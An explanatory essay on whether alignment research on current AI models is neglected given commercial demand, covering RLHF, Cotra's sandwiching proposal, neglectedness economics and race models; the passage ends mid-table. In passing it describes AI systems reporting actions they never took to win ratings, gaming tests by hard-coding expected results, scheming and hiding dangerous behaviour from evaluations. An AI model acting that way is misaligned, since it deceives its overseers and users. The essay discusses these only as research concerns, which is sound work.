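# Is alignment research on current AI models neglected, given commercial demand for useful AI?

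## What neglectedness means for alignment research

Alignment research aims to get AI systems to try to do what their developers or users intend. Foundations, governments and universities fund some of it, and so do companies that sell AI systems, because a model that doesn't do what users want is a poor product. This commercial interest has led to a dispute over whether alignment research on current models is neglected. Current models are those that exist or will soon be released, as opposed to hypothetical future systems far more capable than people. If companies will fund alignment work on current models anyway, charitable and public money might do more good elsewhere.

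For example, a donor might give $1 million to a university group that studies how to stop today's chatbots from making things up. The companies behind the chatbots want honest models too, since customers who keep getting false answers eventually leave. If the group succeeds and the chatbots improve, a company might have found the same method in the same year with its own money, in which case the gift changed little except who paid. The gift mattered more if the company would have found the method three years later, or settled for a cheaper fix that works only where customers can catch the error. The donor's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with the gift and what would have happened without it, so it can't be measured from the chatbots' improvement alone.

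### Which work counts

Alignment is defined by what an AI system tries to do, so an assistant that books the wrong train because it misread the timetable has a competence problem rather than an alignment problem. It would have an alignment problem if it reported a booking it never made because such reports earned high ratings in training. Capabilities research is work meant to make AI systems able to do more, whatever its effect on safety.

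It also matters to a donor who would otherwise pay for the work. Companies need to do product safety work anyway to make a model fit to sell, such as stopping a customer-service bot from inventing refund policies. Safety-specific alignment work aims to prevent serious harm and brings its funder little or no product benefit. Research that uses today's models to practice supervising much more capable ones is close to this second kind, because a company can sell this year's model without it.

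People dispute all of these boundaries. *Alignment and capabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a site for discussing how to do the most good), gives the example of a chess program. Its programmers intend it to win, so a version that wins more often is both more capable and better aligned with their intentions. The example is less convincing if alignment concerns only what the program is trying to do, since a weak program may be trying just as hard to win. The post's other example seems more relevant to real research. Debate, a 2018 safety proposal in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge, also improved accuracy at classifying images.

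TW123, a user of the same forum, describes the resulting quarrel. Some people accuse AI companies of doing capabilities research and calling it alignment, while others think the two are so closely tied that good alignment research always produces capability gains. Christiano's *AI alignment topics*, a notice about research funding, allows for this overlap by asking for work that advances alignment more than it advances AI in general. That is a sensible test of whether research does more good than harm, but it doesn't show who would otherwise have paid for the work. A method for making chatbots honest with their customers could easily pass the test even if every AI company was already about to pay for it.

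### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The overlap is clearest in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique that researchers worried about AI risk helped to develop and that companies then built into their products. It trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The method usually starts with a language model that has already been trained on examples written by people, and then follows three steps.

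First, the model produces two or more responses to the same request, and a human rater picks the better one. Comparing responses is easier than writing one, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that raters do not have to write a perfect response themselves.

Second, the developers fit a reward model, a separate program that takes a request *x* and an answer *y* and returns a score *r*(*x*, *y*). *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the standard rule that turns two scores into a predicted preference:

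P(rater prefers *y*₁ to *y*₂) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)), where σ(*d*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)).

The predicted chance is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% with a one-point lead, and about 95% with a three-point lead. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until these predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

Third, the developers train the language model using the reward model. The language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The developers can then collect new comparisons and repeat the process.

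In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. They hired 40 contractors and used some 33,000 requests to train the reward model. On tasks that called for answers based only on the supplied text, the resulting models made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. OpenAI was therefore paying for roughly what the honesty donor wants. The project came from the company's alignment team, and most of its data were requests typed in by customers. It was alignment research by the definition above and plainly useful for the product, and anyone who counts instruction-following as an ability could also call it capabilities research.

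But it did not cover everything the donor might care about. A reward model learns what raters prefer, so a false answer can score as well as a true one if no rater notices the error. Ouyang and colleagues write that the procedure aligns the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The usual framework for comparing causes began in philanthropy. In *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas* (2014), Karnofsky used three criteria to choose policy causes for GiveWell, the charity evaluator he had co-founded: importance, or how much humanitarian benefit a victory would bring; tractability, or the prospect of achieving one; and crowdedness, or how much existing advocacy already pushed for similar goals. He warned that he could assess all three only roughly, and that an area can be crowded in some respects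 but not others, for example with a lot of academic research but little think-tank work. Alignment could easily be like this, with many engineers tuning chatbots and almost no one working on some other part of the problem.

Neglectedness is crowdedness turned round: how few resources a problem receives relative to what it could use, now and in the expected future. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours made the framework quantitative. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, three factors multiply to give the good that one extra dollar does:

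- importance: the good done by solving a given share of the problem;
- tractability: the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve;
- neglectedness: the percentage increase in resources that one extra dollar represents.

The last factor is 1/*R*, where *R* is current spending, because an extra dollar increases a small field's resources by a larger percentage than a big field's. If tractability stays the same as the field grows, each doubling of spending solves the same share of the problem. Total benefit then rises with log *R*, and the value of the next dollar is proportional to 1/*R*.

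Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives a reason to expect logarithmic returns. He imagines a field of many separate problems whose difficulty ranges over several orders of magnitude and isn't strongly linked to the value of solving them. Researchers solve the easiest problems first, and each later batch takes ten times the resources of the one before and brings about the same amount of benefit. As evidence, he cites drug approvals in the United States, which rose steadily while spending grew exponentially, although he grants that other causes may have contributed.

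An invented example shows what the formula implies. One field spends $20 million a year and another spends $500 million, and they are equally important and equally tractable. An extra $1 million is a 5% increase in the small field and a 0.2% increase in the large one, so it does 25 times as much good in the small field. (The exact logarithms give 24.4.)

The 25-fold figure is uncertain because it depends on the logarithmic rule, which Cotton-Barratt expects to fail at the beginning and end of a field. He mentions a study of scientific contributors that found a square-root pattern in young fields. Under square-root returns, the value of an extra dollar falls with √*R*, so the small field's advantage shrinks from 25-fold to fivefold. He is unsure how well the number of contributors tracks progress, but alignment is a young field, so the smaller advantage may be closer to the truth.

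A worse problem is that the $20 million and $500 million figures might describe the same field under different definitions. Counting only safety-specific alignment work gives a small *R*, and adding everything companies spend on making models follow instructions gives a much bigger one. 80,000 Hours warns that a narrow definition can make almost any problem look more pressing, and insists on using the same definition for importance as for neglectedness. It also discusses indirect effort, meaning resources that self-interested groups, or people working on related problems, put into a problem without aiming at it. Its example is ageing, where general biomedical research has probably produced most of the progress. It normally leaves such effort out of *R* and gives the problem a lower tractability score instead, on the grounds that others will already have tried many of the promising approaches.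 Including the effort in *R*, suitably weighted, would give about the same answer, but counting company spending in *R* and also lowering alignment's tractability score because of it would count the same effort twice.

Some critics would put less weight on neglectedness. *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours and the wider effective altruism movement prize it with very little justification. Dickens (2016), in *Evaluation frameworks*, accepts the three factors for a rough overview but would drop them once there is enough information to estimate a particular grant's effect directly. Dickens's point seems to merit some attention for work that companies might also fund, because the size of a field does not show which of its projects would go ahead without the donor.

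### Work that would happen anyway

If companies would have done 75% of the work that the donor funds in the $20 million field, at the same time and to the same standard, only a quarter of that work is additional, and the gift is worth a quarter as much. Its advantage over a gift to the $500 million field drops from 25-fold to a little over sixfold, assuming that a gift to the larger field displaces nothing. Displacement would have to reach 96% before the advantage disappeared. A critic who argues that a small field is a poor choice therefore needs to show a great deal of displacement, not just that companies do some similar work.

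The 75% figure also leaves the timing unclear. "It will happen anyway" can mean that a company is doing the work now, that a company will do it later without help, or that a company will do it well enough before anyone badly needs it. People confuse these claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. A thriving market for honest chatbots makes it likely that somebody will eventually build better lie detectors for AI models, but it is much weaker evidence that the detectors will arrive before people rely on those models for decisions that nobody can check.

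Even if the work is certain to happen later, doing it sooner has value. Cotton-Barratt argues that a solvable research problem will probably be solved eventually whatever any one funder does, so extra research mainly brings the solution forward. In Cotton-Barratt's simplest model, the solution arrives all at once and other funders carry on as before. If the field spends *R* dollars in the year of the solution, one extra dollar today brings the solution forward by 1/*R* years. In the $20 million field, $1 million buys a twentieth of a year, or about 18 days. In the $500 million field, it buys about 17 and a half hours. If the solution is worth $1 billion a year to the world, the $1 million gift is worth $50 million in the small field and $2 million in the large one, again a 25-fold difference.

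Crowded fields can also score well in this model. Cotton-Barratt applies a fuller version to nuclear fusion, assuming spending of $5 billion a year, an annual benefit of $1,000 billion and a 50% chance of success by the time the world has spent 100 times as much as it has so far. This gives $1,000 billion × 0.5 / ($5 billion × log 100), or about $22 of benefit for every dollar. Fusion scores well despite the high spending because the potential benefit is so large.

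These calculations assume that each year of delay is about equally harmful. That is reasonable for a cheaper source of energy, but it may not hold for alignment work meant to prevent a disaster, where a method that arrives a month too late could be worth very little. Suppose the dangerous moment is equally likely to come at any time in the next ten years, and the method would arrive within the same period. Bringing the method forward by 18 days then raises the chance that it arrives first by about half a percentage point. Whether that is worth $1 million depends on how bad the disaster would be. If the method was going to arrive long before the danger anyway, having it 18 days sooner would do nothing to prevent the disaster.

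The value of a gift also depends on how companies respond to it. Cotton-Barratt assumes that other funders do not react to an extra gift, and he says that this assumption could fail in either direction. A successful project may persuade a company to put more into honesty research, or the company may decide that the university's work is enough and move its engineers elsewhere. He counts the freed resources as a benefit, discounted if their new use is less valuable than what the donor would have chosen. At an AI company, the new use might well be capabilities research, which a donor who thinks AI is already advancing too fast would count as a cost.

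## The argument that commercial demand is enough, and the reply

In March 2021 Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published "The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models". She wanted more people to practise alignment on existing language models, and she expected some readers to object that companies would do this without help. She stated the objection in a heading, "Isn't this not neglected because lots of people want useful AI?" Her answer defends one particular kind of research and would not work for everything that people call alignment.

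### Health advice and sandwiching

Cotra calls a model narrowly superhuman if it is, or could become, better than some group of people at a particular task. Her main example is health advice from GPT-3. The model had been trained on a huge amount of writing about illness, so it could plausibly advise a sick person better than strangers on Reddit or Facebook would. But OpenAI had trained it to continue text, so it tended to answer like a random internet user. Cotra asks how people with less medical knowledge than GPT-3 could get the best advice it was capable of giving, and how they could tell whether they had got it.

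Ordinary RLHF doesn't solve this problem, since a rater who misses a medical error may reward it. Cotra looks for tasks with this difficulty and calls them "fuzzy", meaning nobody can write a program that scores the answers adequately. She contrasts them with Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero plays moves that top players might not recognise as good, but whether it wins or loses each game is enough to train it.

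Her suggested method is sandwiching, which places a model between people who know less than it does and people who know more. In one of her projects, expert software engineers first train a model to write short functions that solve simple puzzles, using their own demonstrations and feedback. The researchers then try to train an equally good model with supervisors who can't write code. They might train other models to explain technical terms, split each puzzle into parts small enough for a beginner to judge, or get the model to explain its choices in simpler language. The gap between the two versions shows how much the beginners missed.

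One reader of the essay insisted that no expert data should reach the beginners' training process, and Cotra agreed that this was a major goal. Once a model knows more than every expert, its developers will have no expert data to use, so they need to know whether a method works without it. Researchers have since run experiments of this kind.

Cotra hoped that such practice would build tools and know-how, and that it would give people more trustworthy AI assistants before far more powerful systems arrived. It might also help researchers find or test a lasting solution to alignment. But a company that wants a good coding assistant might not bother with work like the coding project, because it can hire programmers to train the assistant and would gain little this year from learning how to manage without them.

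### Why Cotra thinks companies would leave it undone

Cotra accepts that her proposal overlaps with what companies want. She thinks a project probably doesn't count unless it produces a useful model, because a worthless task would give researchers poor practice for the real problem. But she lists three things a profit-seeking company would do differently.

A company can often improve its results by training a bigger model, whereas the researchers Cotra has in mind would try to get more out of a model of fixed size. A company also has reason to pick the easiest tasks that customers will pay for, such as those where imitating people is good enough or where a program can score the results. Cotra's researchers would look for difficult tasks, and sandwiching deliberately makes them harder by excluding the best available supervisors. Finally, a company can use any trick that suits its own product,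 as when engineers at self-driving car companies hard-code much of what they know about driving. Cotra wants methods that would work in many fields and on a model 100 times bigger, and she thinks such methods are rarely the most profitable to build right now.

Her point about general methods is probably the weakest of these. A company that sells one assistant to doctors, programmers and everyone else would gain from a method that works for all of them. Her point about difficult tasks seems stronger, because a company has little reason to study how to do without expert supervisors while it can still hire them. It will have a reason once its models surpass the experts, but the research will already be late by then.

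### Her guesses about money and timing

Cotra thought that most commercial spending on AI went either to specific applications or to making general models bigger. She guessed that work based on human demonstrations and feedback received at most hundreds of millions of dollars a year, compared with tens of millions for other alignment research and tens of billions for AI as a whole. These figures didn't come from a count, and they predate ChatGPT's release by more than a year, so they are no guide to spending now.

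Even in 2021, the figures partly supported the argument that commercial demand is enough. At the high end, human feedback was getting about ten times as much money as the rest of alignment research. Under the 1/*R* rule, an extra dollar for human feedback would then do about a tenth as much good as one for the rest, other things being equal. Cotra's case therefore depends on her narrower claim that very few commercial projects, if any, resembled those she proposed, and that little of the money went to general methods for going beyond what human supervisors can judge. This makes the field small again by defining it more narrowly, so 80,000 Hours' warning about narrow definitions applies. The narrower work has to be important in its own right, however important human feedback is in general.

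Cotra predicted that commercial work along these lines would grow significantly, and that most of the practical know-how would come eventually whatever donors did. She thought outside effort could bring it forward and improve its quality. Without a push from the effective altruism movement, she guessed, there would be less of the work and it would arrive a couple of years later. Her one historical example is an OpenAI project in which Christiano's team used RLHF to summarise text. She thought it happened about a year earlier because of him. Cotra and the people she is answering largely agree about what will eventually happen, but disagree about whether a year or two matters and how good the work will be.

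Cotra also thinks it matters who does the work. An engineer who uses human feedback to improve Facebook's news feed may learn something relevant, but probably won't spend a career on the questions that matter for much more capable systems. Someone who took up the work out of concern about those systems would keep looking for ways to make it more like the eventual problem, and would trade ideas with other alignment researchers. This suggests that the companies' version is a poor substitute, so a donor's project could still be worth something after a company had done a similar one. It doesn't show that companies will leave the work undone.

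Cotra also thinks that, for most people, the value of joining a field first rises with the number of people already in it and falls only later. This conflicts with the usual formula, in which each extra dollar does less good than the last. A newcomer to an empty field has nobody to learn from, and an experienced researcher has nobody to hire and no audience that could act on the results. She placed practical alignment research near the rising part of the curve but warned that this could change rapidly. If she was right, some commercial activity would have made a donation more valuable. However, she calls her view a personal intuition, and a donor can't use it to tell when the peak has passed.

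Some people also feared that impressive results would attract more investment in AI generally. Cotra replied that AI as a whole received about 100 times as much money as the work she was proposing, so each extra dollar spent on that work would have to attract at least $100 to AI to speed up both in the same proportion. She added that altruistic researchers would partly displace people who would have done similar work for profit. This second point is hard to reconcile with her case, because displacement reduces the benefit of the research as well as the harm. Anyone who relies on it to show that the research won't speed up AI can't also claim the research's full value.

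### Comments from two critics

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and usually a critic of alignment research done elsewhere, commented on a draft. He wrote "Strong agree with this entire section" beside the section on neglectedness. His support is unexpected, but he gave no reasons, so it adds no new argument. He also said that if he saw a proposal as good as the summarising project and Open Philanthropy was delaying it, he would write to other funders or possibly have MIRI pay for it.

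He had more doubts about the method. He would have preferred researchers to find GPT-3's medical knowledge inside the model and get the model to apply it, instead of using feedback to shape its behavior from outside. He warned that a sandwiching method might succeed on a weak model but fail on one that could model human psychology in detail.

Evan Hubinger, another MIRI researcher, argued that researchers who have to produce a model that gives good medical advice will spend much of their time on engineering that is specific to medicine and has little to do with alignment. He suggested asking them to make GPT-3 answer honestly instead. Cotra thought that they would then mostly correct mistakes that people can already spot. Hubinger thought this was a good point but still worried about "a lot of useless product engineering".

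He also thought that better tools and better AI assistants were reasonably likely to come by default, so the main reason to support the work would be the search for a lasting solution. Cotra replied that a lasting solution was pretty likely to come by default too, and that in every case she was thinking about speed.

### The Projection Problem

In 2026 an opinion piece called "The Projection Problem" revived the objection and applied it to a wider range of work. Its author accepts that superintelligent AI could threaten humanity's survival and wants more research on that danger, but thinks that researchers who start from that concern often end up instead doing what a company's own safety team would do to get a product ready for sale. In the author's account, they reason that alignment is the most important problem and that aligning current systems is the way to learn to align future ones,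 then spend their time on evaluations (tests of what a model can do and tends to do), red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave) and monitoring.

The author considers this work valuable but thinks that companies should pay for it. Apollo, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has already persuaded AI companies to do so, and other people have started similar for-profit firms. The author therefore concludes that donors with money for neglected research should spend it elsewhere. Actual sales are better evidence than a general appeal to demand, but they don't show that companies buy every test a donor would want. Companies have less reason to pay for a test that might keep a model off the market than for one that helps them release it.

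Cotra had conceded part of this in 2021. She thought reliability was no more neglected than helpfulness on fuzzy tasks, because a company can avoid fuzzy tasks but can't easily sell a product that keeps failing. The 2026 objection therefore applies less to her proposal than to red-teaming an ordinary chatbot.

Evaluators might reply that their tests for deception or self-preservation are about future dangers, whatever companies think of them. The author thinks that a current model given conflicting goals in an artificial scenario will reason its way to some answer, so the test measures only its ability to reason. This objection is separate from the one about money, because if such tests provide no evidence about future systems, donors shouldn't pay for them even if no company will. It also rests on the author's judgement that current models are too inconsistent to keep up a deceptive plan,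 and such judgements go out of date quickly.

One reader doubted that companies have the incentive the author describes, since competition seemed to reward releasing the next big model as quickly as possible. This doubt is serious because a company may need some safety work to sell a model, but much less than a cautious outsider would want. The same reader expected that the people now making language models safer would largely be the ones who later align superintelligent systems, and that they would bring technical lessons and experience of working with AI companies. That may be true, but it's a weaker case for donations, because companies could already be paying these people to learn.

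The author compares the situation to self-driving cars. If donors worried about rogue vehicles paid many teams to make existing vehicles safer, the teams would do useful work, and people would adopt the vehicles sooner as a result. Better-aligned language models likewise attract more customers, whose money helps pay for more capable models. A donor who thinks AI is advancing too fast would be helping to speed it up by funding this work.

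The comparison with cars is reasonable about adoption, although it doesn't show how large the effect is. It's less convincing about whether companies can manage safety by themselves. Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* explains that car safety research mostly involves testing a design, trying another if the test goes badly, and feeling fairly confident if it goes well. An AI system that passes a test may be safe, or it may have become good at hiding dangerous behaviour. Drivers notice when cars crash and can buy from another company, but customers can't punish an AI company for a fault that neither they nor the company can see.

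It's also difficult to sort research projects into product safety and everything else. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simple definition under which research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They find the definition appealing but argue that it conflicts with how people in the field tend to talk. It covers both work to stop a chatbot from giving dangerous medical advice and work to prevent human extinction. A donor needs to know who would otherwise pay for the research, and the answer can differ between parts of a single project. A method for detecting lies could protect customers this year and later help researchers supervise a much more capable model, but a company might pay for only as much of the work as its customers need.

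### What companies get for their money

In her 2023 essay *The Artificiality of Alignment*, Jessica Dai, then a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley, describes much alignment work as product development in disguise. She observes that RLHF is almost perfectly suited to building better products, and compares it to the focus groups that companies have long used in design and marketing. She accepts that the research problems are difficult and doesn't want anyone to stop working on them, but she finds it a little too coincidental that the main alignment methods are so good for business.

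Dai worries about what these methods leave out. OpenAI and Anthropic trained their chatbots to give answers people would find helpful, harmless and honest. Those aims are sensible, but choosing values for a useful product is easier than choosing values that would prevent a catastrophe. The training may also improve only how a model sounds. Dai notes that under some of Anthropic's written principles, the preferred answer is the one that implies the model has good intentions, and a model could learn to give that impression without having them. She also asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M. Both produced a shy, studious girl called Mei, which Dai took as a sign that a chatbot trained not to use slurs can still contain stereotypes. One question to two chatbots is weak evidence, but it illustrates the kind of fault a company might leave alone if customers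 didn't complain.

Dai and "The Projection Problem" agree that a lot of alignment work serves companies' products. "The Projection Problem" concludes that donors can leave that work to companies, while Dai concludes that companies may well fail to prevent serious harm however much of it they do. Both conclusions could be right, and a donor who accepted both would fund research that has no use in a product.

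The best argument that commercial demand is enough concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks such as writing software with little supervision. In an online exchange, one participant argued that poor alignment was probably the biggest obstacle to their commercial use. Businesses don't want an agent that leaks personal information, or one that writes the expected test results into its code to make it look correct. A sceptic replied that AI companies would get more for their money by making models cheaper, more capable or more engaging, and would gain little from studying how models work inside or from preventing scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals of its own.

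The defender of commercial demand answered that companies had already put so much work into performance and cost that further gains there were harder to find. A business that buys agents to automate office work cares whether they scheme, not whether they are engaging. This argument is persuasive for faults that show up in ordinary use, but less so for scheming, because buyers can't choose the supplier whose agents scheme least unless somebody can detect scheming.

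### What the argument needs

To get from "companies want useful AI" to "this research is not neglected", several other things have to be true:

- Customers want what the research would produce.
- Companies respond by doing the research, when they could also train a bigger model, choose easier tasks or patch the visible fault.
- They do enough of it before anyone badly needs the results.
- The people who need the results can get them.

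"The Projection Problem" makes a good case that there is demand for evaluations and monitoring. Cotra doesn't deny that people want good health advice. But no customer asks for an assistant whose trainers knew nothing about medicine, so demand for the advice is only indirectly demand for sandwiching.

She disagrees more firmly about how companies would respond, and so does the reader who worried about fast releases. David Krueger, an AI researcher, calls it fallacious to assume that other people will address a problem if it is real. He was writing about structural risks, such as competition that leads companies to put safety second, and his reason seems to apply here too. In a social dilemma, each company can see the danger and still not act, because it would lose ground to rivals if it slowed down alone.

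Whether alignment will be solved in time is harder to judge. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* guesses that alignment is about 10% to 20% done and not on track to be finished before superintelligence arrives. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that current techniques rely on human supervision, so they might work now but predictably fail on systems more capable than their supervisors. A company could then satisfy all its customers and still leave the most important research undone. But even if alignment is badly behind schedule, donations could be a poor use of money, because the problem may be so hard that extra researchers would barely speed up progress.

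People discuss access to the results less often. Cotra touches on this when she says that experience is worth less if the wider alignment community can't draw on it. Companies do sometimes share their methods, as OpenAI did when it published its work on training GPT-3 to follow instructions, but they have less reason to share a method that gives them an advantage over their rivals.

Because the argument needs all four claims, moderate doubts about each add up. Suppose a donor gives each claim an 80% chance of being true if the ones before it are true. The chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If the gift is worthless when they all hold and keeps its full value otherwise, it keeps about 59% of its value on average. The donor would have to be about 99% sure of every claim to cancel the 25-fold advantage of the $20 million field over the $500 million one. But assuming that the gift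 otherwise keeps its full value is too favourable to it, because companies that do most of the research slightly late still displace much of what the donor pays for.

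## What companies have an incentive to research

A company deciding whether to pay for research compares the cost with the part of the benefit it can keep. Suppose a project costs $10 million and cuts the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. That reduction is worth $100 million to society. But the company expects to bear only 5% of the harm, through lawsuits, fines and lost customers, so the reduction is worth $5 million to the company and it turns the project down. If the project would also earn $8 million from customers, it would be worth $13 million to the company, which would then pay for it without outside funding.

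Companies can also scale down many projects. Suppose a $4 million version would earn the same $8 million but cut the risk by only a fifth as much. After costs, the company makes $5 million on the small version and $3 million on the full one, so it chooses the small one. The other $6 million of work would be worth $80 million to society, but only $4 million to the company. Someone looking at the company's spending would see a real alignment project with a sensible budget, and could easily conclude that it didn't need donors.

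### Harm to others and knowledge that rivals can copy

The 5% figure represents an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the deal between buyer and seller. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, accept that markets usually give companies some reason to make safe products, because customers avoid dangerous ones and courts award damages. But they expect AI to hurt many people who never bought it. For example, when a court buys biased software to assess defendants awaiting trial, the defendants suffer from its mistakes.

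A company also can't lose more than it owns, so a company worth $5 billion that causes $100 billion of harm bears at most 5% of it. Askell and colleagues note that companies may therefore give too little weight to catastrophes. The leading AI companies are worth far more than $5 billion and could bear a larger share of that harm, but a large enough disaster would still exceed their worth. Victims also have to show who hurt them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists diffuse, delayed or hard-to-trace harms among those that companies have less incentive to prevent.

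The $8 million from customers is also uncertain, because rivals may copy the method. If competition cut that to $3 million, the full project would be worth $8 million to the company, which would turn it down again. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that safety research often produces such spillovers and that companies have to pay most of its cost upfront. It concludes that they probably do too little exploratory safety research. Public grants are the usual remedy. The paper suggests requiring AI companies to buy insurance, perhaps from an insurer they jointly own, which would in effect make them pool money for safety research.

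But spillovers can't be the whole explanation, because capabilities research also helps rivals and companies still spend enormous amounts on it. A more capable model can earn a lot of money in the months before rivals catch up, while a method that makes a rare disaster less likely may earn nothing in that time. A company could keep the safety method secret to protect any earnings from it, but then other developers' models would stay as dangerous as before.

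### What buyers can see

As with scheming, customers can't reward safety that they can't see. Askell and colleagues compare this to judging aviation software. Waiting to see which systems cause accidents is a bad way for buyers to judge safety when the accidents can't be undone. An overconfident company will also spend too little on safety, even if it would bear all the harm itself.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. Competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. But the supplier may invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full value that its safety work creates for others. This would particularly hurt alignment research, because the supplier trains the model. A firm that builds a customer-service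 bot can add filters and checks, but it usually can't change how its supplier trained the model.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) is more optimistic. In one of its examples, a doctor consults AI models from several drug companies, each biased towards its own company's drugs. If the biases cancel out on average, the doctor can learn as much by consulting all of them as from one perfectly aligned model. The result requires some weighted average of the companies' goals to be close to the user's own. This could work well for biases that differ between companies, but not for faults that all the models share. Companies that train their models in similar ways could easily end up with similar faults.

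Businesses' demand for trustworthy agents may not be enough either. In the model of *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), an agent splits a firm's computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task. The agent diverts less if it also values the firm's main activity, for example because the firm's revenue pays for the agent's computing. But if the diversion also harms other firms, the people investing in AI may ignore part of the harm. This is the same problem as the 5% in the first example, and it arises even though every firm wants its own agent to behave.

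There is little direct evidence on how these incentives balance. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found no direct studies of safety investment in the AI market, and drew instead on economic theory and studies of other industries. It also noted that a risky release could damage a company's reputation for years, which may give companies more reason to invest in safety than short-term competition suggests.

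### Races

Being first can be valuable enough to make a company skip precautions it would otherwise take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an extreme case in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

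The winner gets 1 if its AI succeeds, and everyone gets 0 in a disaster. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, then with *n* teams the safety level settles at

*s* = *µ*/(*en*), or 1 if that is lower.

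Suppose two teams with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1 both start out completely safe. If one team cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by about one point, and a win is worth 1 more than a loss. The cut also adds a one-point risk of disaster if that team wins, which happens half the time. The expected gain is therefore twice the expected loss, so both teams cut. As safety falls, a win becomes less valuable because it is more likely to end in disaster. The teams stop cutting at *s* = 0.5, where the chance of disaster is 50%.

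With five teams, the chance of disaster would be 80%. With two teams and *e* = 0.5, both would take full precautions and the chance would be zero. In the original two-team race, the chance rises from 50% to about 67% if each team learns its own capability, or if everyone's capability is public.

In this model, no outcome is worse for the teams than a disaster, yet they still risk one. Racing can therefore lead to too little safety even when a company would bear the full consequences of its own mistakes. But Askell and colleagues question several of the model's strong assumptions. Companies that enter a market late sometimes do better because they can learn from the leader. AI development may also have no finish line, and companies that deal with each other repeatedly have more chance to build trust.

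Askell and colleagues also ask why drug companies, which gain from reaching the market quickly, don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the likeliest reason is that regulation, lawsuits and customers make drug companies pay for their failures. The same pressures could make cooperation between AI companies easier. Suppose, to put invented numbers on their argument, that a company gets 10 if it and its only rival are both careful, 0 if it alone is careful, 8 if only the rival is careful and 4 if neither is. If *p* is the chance that the rival will be careful, being careful pays when

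10*p* > 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* has to be more than two-thirds. If a regulator fines each careless company 2, the 8 becomes 6 and the 4 becomes 2, and a one-third chance is enough.

Research could also change the race by lowering the alignment tax, which is the performance, time or money lost in making a model aligned. A racing company would gladly use a method that made its model safer without slowing the company down, but it has less reason to look for one if the same researchers could make this year's model more capable. Askell and colleagues suggest that companies work on such problems together, but in 2019 they found little active collaboration, partly because research is hard to separate from companies' product plans. They also note that assuming companies care only about profit is a worst case. Employees and founders often care about the consequences of their work,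 so companies may fund research that the calculations above would rule out.

### How much a society would pay

If companies underinvest, the size of the gap depends on how much spending would be worthwhile. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates this for the risk that AI causes human extinction. He starts with a rule in which *s* is now the share of income that a society spends on reducing the risk:

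*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness of spending × size of the risk × value of life.

He supposes that spending 1% more lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level. He takes the risk to be 1%, and values an average American's remaining life at $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption. Multiplying 0.01 by 1% by 180 gives 1.8%, so the society should spend roughly 1.8% of its income.

His full model gives much higher figures. Jones assumes a 1% risk over ten years, half of which spending could remove. He also assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, in which the best level averaged 8.1%. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

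The effectiveness figures are assumptions, and nobody has measured how much risk a dollar of alignment research removes. Jones's spending would also cover every way of reducing the risk, not just alignment research. But 1% of American GDP is nearly $300 billion a year, thousands of times the tens of millions that Cotra guessed in 2021 for alignment research other than human feedback, so the estimate could be far too high and still leave a large gap.

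Jones gets these numbers without putting any value on future generations. But the decision-maker in his model receives the whole benefit of the spending, and an AI company wouldn't. He calls the externalities of AI companies' actions huge, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

### What three companies published

Economic models can suggest that companies do too little research, but a donor can't use them to identify which research is missing. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) tried to identify the gaps. They collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They included a paper if it appeared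 on a company's website or if its first author worked at the company, and put each paper in the category that fitted it best.

| Category | What the research tries to do | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on human preferences, including where people struggle to judge the answers | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings | 19 | 24% |
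| Robustness | Keep a model reliable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
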